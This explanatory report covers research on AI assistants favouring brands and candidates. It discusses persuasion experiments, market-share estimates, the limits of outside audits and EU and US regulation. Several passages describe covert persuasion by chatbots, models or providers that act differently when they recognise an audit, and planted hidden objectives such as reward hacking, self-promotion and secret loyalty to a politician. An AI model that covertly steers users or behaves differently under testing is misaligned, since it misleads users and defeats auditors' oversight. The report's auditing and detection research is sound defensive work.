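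People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search. Zac and Gal report in an article for the website ProMarket that the increase was largest with the customised version, at over one euro on average. The products' Amazon ratings did not differ meaningfully between the groups. Participants who used chatbots reported lower trust and found the task harder, so the extra spending doesn't seem to come from a more pleasant experience.

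People may have spent more with the chatbots partly because of the favouritism toward famous brands that audits of shopping advice have found. According to Zac and Gal, Amazon's search tends to show products that sell well, while the chatbots recommended established brands, which often cost more. If this explanation is right, an assistant can raise people's spending without anyone instructing it to.

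The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the groups differed in more than the brands they saw. A chat window also makes it harder to scan 50 prices at once, which might lead people to spend more even if the chatbot didn't favor any brand. Ratings are also a rough measure of quality, because buyers may give four stars both to an 8-euro T-shirt that is good for the price and to a 12-euro one that lasts longer.

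A more direct test would be to give two groups the same chatbot and change only how often it named each brand. One group could receive its usual recommendations, while the other received recommendations in proportion to each brand's market share. Any difference in what the two groups bought would be the effect of favouritism.

### Conversations about candidates

For named candidates, the main evidence comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that tried to win their support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers had told it to be respectful and stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarise the results:

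- support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100
- the effect was stronger among people who initially opposed that candidate
- about a third of the effect remained a month later

These are points on a scale of support, not percentages of votes. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for Harris. Vargiu and Nai compare the result with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but that figure measures votes rather than support. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more resistant than people who trust an assistant's advice.

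The small effect is consistent with the search experiments, in which biased results moved people less when they already knew the candidates. Lin and colleagues found much larger shifts, more than ten points on the same scale, in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had presumably thought less about that proposal than about Trump.

Fact-checks of thousands of the chatbots' statements found that most were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. The same happened in further experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

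Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in Science the same month, studied policy issues instead of candidates. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 issues with 19 models. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. That combination was also less accurate, so a chatbot optimised for persuasion may also mislead people more.

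People don't always act on the opinions they give in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, such as whether participants donated a bonus payment or did a clicking task to raise money. Conversations with AI had sizeable effects on these behaviours too. The effects may not carry over to voting, because people vote days or months after a conversation.

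### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Researchers arranged all of these political conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

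After eight weeks of using a biased assistant, people's support for a basic income of $1,500 a month had moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an unbiased assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of this gap. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, 40 percent of participants with a biased assistant never had one that mentioned basic income. On a broader index of three questions, the hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60 percent who had such a conversation, the effect on them was

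0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still only about a sixth of the 0.36 that the open conversation achieved. The hidden arguments were also brief, since the assistant had instructions to raise the subject at most once per relevant session. And the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks.

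Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. That conclusion applies less to shopping and voting advice, because people who ask an assistant which phone to buy or which party to vote for have already raised the subject themselves.

### The effect sizes together

This table gives the results in percentage points where possible. The shift is the difference from the 20 percent baseline for the book experiment, and the average effect of a single push for the two novels.

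| Experiment | Influence | Choice or opinion | Shift toward the promoted side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, US online | Biased search results | Unfamiliar candidates | 18.6 |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | Biased search results | Familiar candidates | 3.6 |
| Epstein and colleagues | One biased spoken answer | Unfamiliar candidates | About 22, if support started at 50% |
| Draws and colleagues | Biased order, balanced page | Debated topics | None detected |
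| Salvi and colleagues | Search placement | E-books | 2.4, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chat placement | E-books | 6.8 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chat told to persuade | E-books | 41.2 |
| Salvi and colleagues | The same, with labels | E-books | 35.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chat told to persuade covertly | E-books | 20.7 |
| Werner and colleagues | Chat told to persuade | Two novels, hypothetical | About 18 |
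| Greubel and colleagues | Chat told to promote the better fund | Investment | 23.6 |
| Greubel and colleagues | Chat told to promote the worse fund | Investment | 29.3 |
| Zac and Gal | Chat told to promote expensive products | Clothing | Over €1 more spent from a €15 budget |
| Lin and colleagues | Chat told to persuade | Harris or Trump | 2–3 on a 0–100 scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat optimised for persuasion | Policy issues | 16 on an opinion scale |
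| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive chat | Basic income | 21 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Basic income | 1, not significant |

The large figures for chatbots all come from systems that researchers had told to persuade, so they measure what a provider could achieve with such instructions. They are a poor estimate of the effect on users when an assistant mentions a famous brand more often because that brand appears more often in its training data.

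The chat condition with neutral descriptions is closer to that case, and its effect was much smaller. But that effect may understate the influence of ordinary favouritism, because readers also saw the other four books. None of these experiments isolated the effect of leaving an option out.

### From exposure to market share

A company would want to know what a tilt in the answers does to its sales. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

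change in market share = extra exposure × uptake × share of purchases made through assistants

Suppose that favouritism raises the share of answers recommending a brand from 30 to 50 percent, which is 20 points of extra exposure. Of the shoppers who see the brand only because of this tilt, 25 percent buy it when they would otherwise have bought something else. And people make 10 percent of all purchases in this market with an assistant's advice. Then

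0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005

so the brand gains 0.5 percentage points of the market. For a brand that started with 30 percent, its sales would rise by less than 2 percent. A brand that started with 2 percent would sell a quarter more.

All three inputs are assumptions, and the uptake is the hardest to justify. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory. It is by Iannelli and Ai, who both work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells analyses of how assistants affect consumers. They linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their browsing records, and looked at what happened after an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it.

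| Within seven days | Expected | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a page for the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The expected rates come from the same people's behaviour in earlier weeks. To check that these people weren't just shopping more, Iannelli and Ai looked at similar brands that did not appear in the same answers. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points and visits to their retailer pages by 0.3. In a broader analysis of all mentions, brands that appeared third or later in an answer gained about as many searches as those that appeared first.

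The study was observational, so an interest in a brand could have led someone both to ask the assistant about it and to search for it afterwards. It also has no data on purchases, and the company doesn't disclose the size of the panel. With those caveats, the finding that an extra 1 percent of people visited a retailer's page suggests that the typical recommendation leads to far fewer purchases than an uptake of 25 percent would imply. People who explicitly ask what to buy are probably more responsive.

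Keeping the other two assumptions and changing only the uptake gives a wide range of results.

| Uptake | Where the figure comes from | Gain in market share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Extra visits to retailer pages | 0.02 points |
| 7% | Chat placement in the book experiment | 0.14 points |
| 25% | The assumption above | 0.5 points |
| 41% | Active persuasion in the book experiment | 0.8 points |

The share of purchases made through assistants is uncertain too. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. This estimate counts people, not purchases, so someone who used an assistant for one purchase out of 20 counts as much as someone who used one for all 20. The share of purchases could therefore be well below 10 percent in many markets, and higher for products that people research carefully, such as laptops.

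The same calculation works for elections. In Pew's survey before the 2026 midterms, about 3 percent of US adults were using chatbots and wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. With the same extra exposure and uptake, the favoured candidate would gain

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0015

or 0.15 percentage points of the vote. In a race between two candidates, the other one loses as much, so the margin changes by 0.3 points. An uptake of 25 percent is probably far too high for candidates as familiar as Harris and Trump, but it could be realistic for a local contest in which voters recognise none of the names.

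## What testing from outside cannot establish

A careful audit may find that an assistant puts brand A first far more often than A's market share warrants, but the training data, the retrieved pages, an instruction from the provider or a payment from A's maker could each have produced the same answers.

An auditor can test some of these causes through the API. If the tilt disappears when web search is off, the retrieved pages probably contribute to it. If the tilt remains, it comes from the model itself, but the model could have learned it from reviews in its training data or from a later round of training in which the provider rewarded answers that favored A. Neither result necessarily holds for the consumer app.

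The sources shown with an answer are weak evidence of why the assistant gave it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that Gemini's citations covered a median of 39 percent of an answer's text, and a citation doesn't prove that the page led to the recommendation. Gemini's API lists the pages behind an answer but not everything the search returned, so an auditor can't tell whether a rival brand was missing from the results or the model left it out.

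Research on online advertising shows how long it can take to trace bias to its cause. A 2013 study gave the first evidence that ads reached people in a biased way. According to *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023), researchers could not attribute such bias to a platform's own algorithm until 2019. Before then, competition from other advertisers or differences in how people used the platform could also have explained it.

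### Which access separates the causes

| What the auditor can examine | What this can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether there is a tilt, and whether it depends on the name or the question | Whether it comes from training, instructions or payment |
| Hidden instructions and logs | Which pages the model read, and whether the tilt survives without the instructions | Why the model itself prefers a brand |
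| Advertising and partnership records | Who paid, for what and when | Whether the payment changed any answers |
| The model and its training data | Whether the preference exists without instructions or search, and which examples could have taught it | Whether anyone wanted it |

An auditor who has the hidden instructions and can rerun the assistant can remove one suspected cause at a time, but causes can work together. Suppose the instructions are to recommend whichever brand reviewers rate highest, and the retrieved reviews favour brand A. Brand A comes first in 60 percent of answers when both are present, and in 40 percent when the auditor removes either one. Whichever one the auditor removes will therefore seem responsible for the whole 20-point tilt. Only a test of all four combinations, with and without each, would show that the tilt depends on both.

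Payment records are useful mainly for their dates. If A's share rose in the week its maker signed a partnership and its rivals' shares didn't, the deal becomes a likely cause. A rerun might not reveal the deal's influence, because if the provider retrained its model to please a partner, the change would not appear in the instructions or the logs.

Researchers with access to a system may still be unable to explain its bias. Twitter's researchers found that its algorithm amplified political content unequally, favoring the right. According to Imana and colleagues, the Twitter researchers could not draw any conclusion about the source of the bias because of confounding factors.

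Intent is even harder to establish. The same instruction to recommend "trusted brands" could be meant to protect users from fraud or to please large advertisers. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that regulators need a company's written policies, evidence of how it applies them and interviews with staff, as well as technical tests. One interview may not be enough, because individual engineers at large companies rarely understand every part of a platform. In the Grok episode of February 2025, users could read the instruction that protected Musk and Trump, but the explanation that an employee had added it without approval came only from xAI.

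### Favouritism that appears only sometimes

Favouritism may be limited to certain users, topics or dates for ordinary reasons, such as a seasonal promotion, a partnership in one country or a detail the assistant remembers about a user. Suppose it affects one in every 1,000 questions people might ask. An audit with 117 randomly chosen questions, the number in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, would miss it completely with a probability of

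0.999¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.89

The auditor would need about 3,000 different questions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is affected. Asking the same 117 questions more often wouldn't raise that chance.

An audit that does include affected cases can still lose them in the average. If an assistant raises A's mention rate from 20 to 60 percent for 2 percent of its users, the overall rate rises by only

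0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points

and most auditors would take that for noise.

A fixed set of questions may have no chance of detecting steering, while randomly drawn questions give the auditor a known chance. If none of the prompts mentions the user's income and the audit always takes place in spring, it will miss a preference that appears only for wealthy users in December, however many answers it collects. Auditors can reduce this risk by replacing some questions in every round and by varying the user's description, the location and the date. They then have to report results for each group separately, which means more tests and more false alarms to correct for.

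### When the provider or the model recognises an audit

These calculations assume that the assistant treats an auditor like any other user. A provider that recognised an audit could switch off a promotion for the auditor's accounts. A model might also behave differently without being instructed to, if it had learned from its training data what tests look like. In either case, the audit would measure only how the assistant behaves during tests.

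A provider could plausibly recognise an audit, because auditors often send many similar questions from new accounts, and a published question set can end up in a model's training data. Social networks have already identified and obstructed auditors. Facebook shut down accounts that New York University's Ad Observatory used for research, and changed its APIs in ways that broke auditing tools, according to Imana and colleagues. No audit of shopping or voting advice appears to have found a provider giving auditors special answers, but an audit that the provider recognised would be unlikely to reveal this.

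An audit is harder to recognise if it uses questions written by real users and sends them from ordinary home internet addresses, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did. An auditor can also ask volunteers to share the answers they received to similar questions. If A appears in 20 percent of the auditor's answers and 50 percent of the volunteers', the audit does not represent ordinary use, but either personalisation or recognition of the audit could explain the gap.

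### Blind tests with a planted preference

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a model to have a hidden preference and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what its developers want. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

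According to Lamerton and Roger's (2026) summary of the exercise in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, methods that examine a model's internal calculations could recover the objective, while asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions. Users can question an assistant, but outsiders can't inspect the internal calculations of the most widely used ones.

Four teams and one model are too few for general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours were forms of favouritism: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, a tendency toward self-promotion, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, where several members of the team work. A language model acting as investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden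 behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue. This tool doesn't look inside the model, but it has to send text without the usual chat format, which consumer websites don't allow. Tools that looked inside the model helped in some cases but were less successful overall than the best prompting tools. More access didn't always produce better audits, partly because the investigator often failed to use its tools or misread their results.

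Self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers, so the investigator could usually find it through chat alone. The favourable treatment of Anthropic's researchers appeared only when a user claimed to be one, and chat rarely revealed it. On two of the four models with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 14 and 15 of 16 runs by using a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

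These success rates don't measure false accusations. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator had that information and was allowed ten guesses. An auditor who examines a real assistant doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour.

### Loyalty to one person, company or state

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a state or an AI company executive, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That description matches Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts, although users could see those searches and probably nobody had planned them.

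Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained such models, which favoured one politician in an extreme and harmful way, but only with a certain kind of user. The three main models showed this loyalty in about 70 percent of conversations when the conditions were met, in at most 2.5 percent when the user was not of that kind, and in at most 1 percent when the conversation concerned a different politician.

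A fixed set of tests, each with ten prompts asked three times, found nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew which users triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 answers out of 30 (17 percent). A general search for hidden favouritism is therefore much weaker than a test of a specific suspicion, such as whether an assistant favours its provider's largest investor.

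Swapping names helped confirm a suspicion. When the tests included both the right politician and the conditions, 18 percent of the answers showed loyalty to that politician, compared with 4 to 8 percent when researchers substituted one of four others.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. A language model that rated samples of training conversations found the harmful ones even when they were a small minority, though it then raised a larger share of false alarms. But these conversations encouraged extreme acts, so each was easy to recognise on its own. Favouritism toward a shop could be invisible in any single example, as it was in the training data Song and colleagues used to create a preference for certain retailers. To find it, an auditor would have to count how often each retailer appears across the whole dataset.

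### Can software detect persuasive wording?

Users seldom notice when they are being steered, so researchers have tried to automate detection. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model detected manipulative framing in their shopping conversations with "moderate accuracy", but they give no figure in their article. Such framing can be mild. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested paying a little more for a black T-shirt because it might last longer, which could also be good advice.

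Advertisements are easier to define. For *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues had language models insert ads into answers from AI search engines, then tested seven detectors on 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without. The subtlest ads mentioned a product in passing and gave factual reasons for choosing it. The best detector found 98.9 percent of these, even when newer models had written them. Another missed 41 percent, and the two simplest missed about half or more.

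About 31 percent of the test answers contained an ad. If hidden ads were much rarer in practice, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The error rates in the experiment imply the following results for 10,000 answers, 100 of which contain a subtle ad.

| Detector | Ads found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, which labels individual words | 99 | About 22 | 82% |
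| MPNet, which compares sentences | 59 | About 31 | 65% |
| Random forest, a simple method suited to phones | 43 | About 530 | 8% |

Even the best detector might do worse on real ads, because Heineking and colleagues used only synthetic ones. Their ads were also added to finished answers, whereas a model that favours a sponsor from the start can shape the whole text. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models gave unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions. A detector that looks for promotional phrases would miss these, and it would certainly miss the omission of a competitor.

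Deciding whether wording is manipulative also takes judgement, and language models have been poor at it. Maier and colleagues cite agreement with human raters of about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual items but below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. Those figures come from an old model, Llama 3 70B, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect judge couldn't tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one in the same words. Software is therefore more useful for flagging suspicious answers than for proving that a provider steered anyone.

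### What the Digital Services Act will open up

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

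Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists the duties in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Several could help auditors find the causes of favouritism:

- OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, such as harm to elections, media pluralism or consumer protection.
- An independent auditor must examine the service every year, but OpenAI chooses the auditor.
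- OpenAI must publish a repository of its advertisements. Auditors could compare a brand's mention rate before, during and after a campaign without the advertiser's help.
- Users must have at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. If this applies to product recommendations, auditors could compare them with and without personalisation.
- Vetted researchers can request internal data.

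*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of data access. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or OpenAI's measures against them. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

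Requests for ChatGPT's hidden instructions or retrieval logs have no precedent yet, because the law's duties haven't begun. A study of election advice would fit the law's purpose well, but someone who wants to know why ChatGPT favours one brand of running shoe would have to connect that to a systemic risk, such as widespread harm to consumers. An ad repository might not include the provider's licensing deals with publishers.

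It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but many of its answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that view is rejected, a recommendation that comes only from the model's training might receive less scrutiny than one based on web pages.

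### Consumer protection and competition law

Consumer law also applies to smaller cases, regardless of the number of users. The main laws are the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in the EU and the Federal Trade Commission Act in the US. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that authorities in both places have actively enforced such laws against deceptive or misleading advertising. Secretly paid recommendations are the clearest target. Zac and Gal point out that the traditional rules concern false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, but an assistant can steer people by choosing which true things to say. They argue that consumer law can still cover such steering when it is unfair, and that lawmakers should consider requiring assistants to act in their users' interests.

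Competition law deals with effects on rival companies as well as on shoppers. An assistant that ranked its provider's products first would raise the same self-preferencing issue as Amazon's search results. Zac and Gal suggest that authorities could also examine recommendations that systematically favour established brands. Such a case would be harder if the bias came from training data and the provider gained nothing from it.

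The EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products, doesn't list generative AI as a separate service. It does cover search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ChatGPT decision makes a designation under that law more plausible, if OpenAI meets its thresholds. According to Search Engine Journal, a Commission decision under the same law in July 2026 allows chatbots with search functions to qualify for access to Google's search data. That could make assistants less dependent on their own search indexes, but it doesn't give auditors access.

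The US had no equivalent of the DSA's researcher access when Imana and colleagues wrote in 2023. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill introduced in December 2022, would have required platforms with at least 25 million monthly users to share data with researchers approved by the National Science Foundation. American authorities can investigate a particular company, but that helps only after someone has found grounds for suspicion, and outside audits are one of the few ways to find them.

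### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Providers have reasons to resist disclosure. A conversation with an assistant can reveal a person's health, debts or politics, and removing the person's name may not make it anonymous. Facebook has argued that EU privacy law limits what it can share with researchers.

Imana and colleagues propose a way to audit a platform without it handing over personal data. On a social network, the auditor would supply a piece of content and a list of users whose traits of interest are known. The platform would calculate how relevant its algorithm considers the content to each user, add random noise, and return only the noisy scores. The noise follows a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one person. In their example, a test for bias in job advertising, the noise meant the auditor needed about four times as many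 people for the same statistical confidence.

A version for assistants could ask the auditor's question through consenting users' accounts, with their memories included, and return only a noisy count of the answers that named each brand. If the fourfold increase in sample size also applied here, a comparison that needed 1,100 answers per group would need 4,400, which a provider could manage. But the provider would run the test, so it would know an audit was taking place, and someone would have to verify that it used the same system its customers use.

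The method also partly addresses the objection about trade secrets, because the auditor never receives the code, the model or the training data. It can show a tilt among real users but not its cause. To find the cause, an auditor may need the hidden instructions or the model itself. The DSA recognises the protection of trade secrets and limits access to vetted researchers. A regulator could also let auditors run tests on the provider's premises without taking anything away. Hidden instructions are perhaps the easiest to disclose, since xAI already publishes Grok's.

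One objection to publishing audits is that sellers could exploit whatever they reveal. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, because a list of the sites that assistants cite shows companies where to seek coverage, and the richest companies are best able to act on it. They published their results anyway, arguing that independent audits and consumer protection require this knowledge. Sellers already pay marketing firms to collect similar data, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage the public and small competitors.

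Some details are still better kept confidential, such as the exact weight an assistant gives to each review site. Auditors also have reason to withhold some of their questions until a test is over, since a provider that saw them in advance could prepare its assistant. Auditors could then publish the questions with the results, so that others can check the work, and write new ones for the next round.
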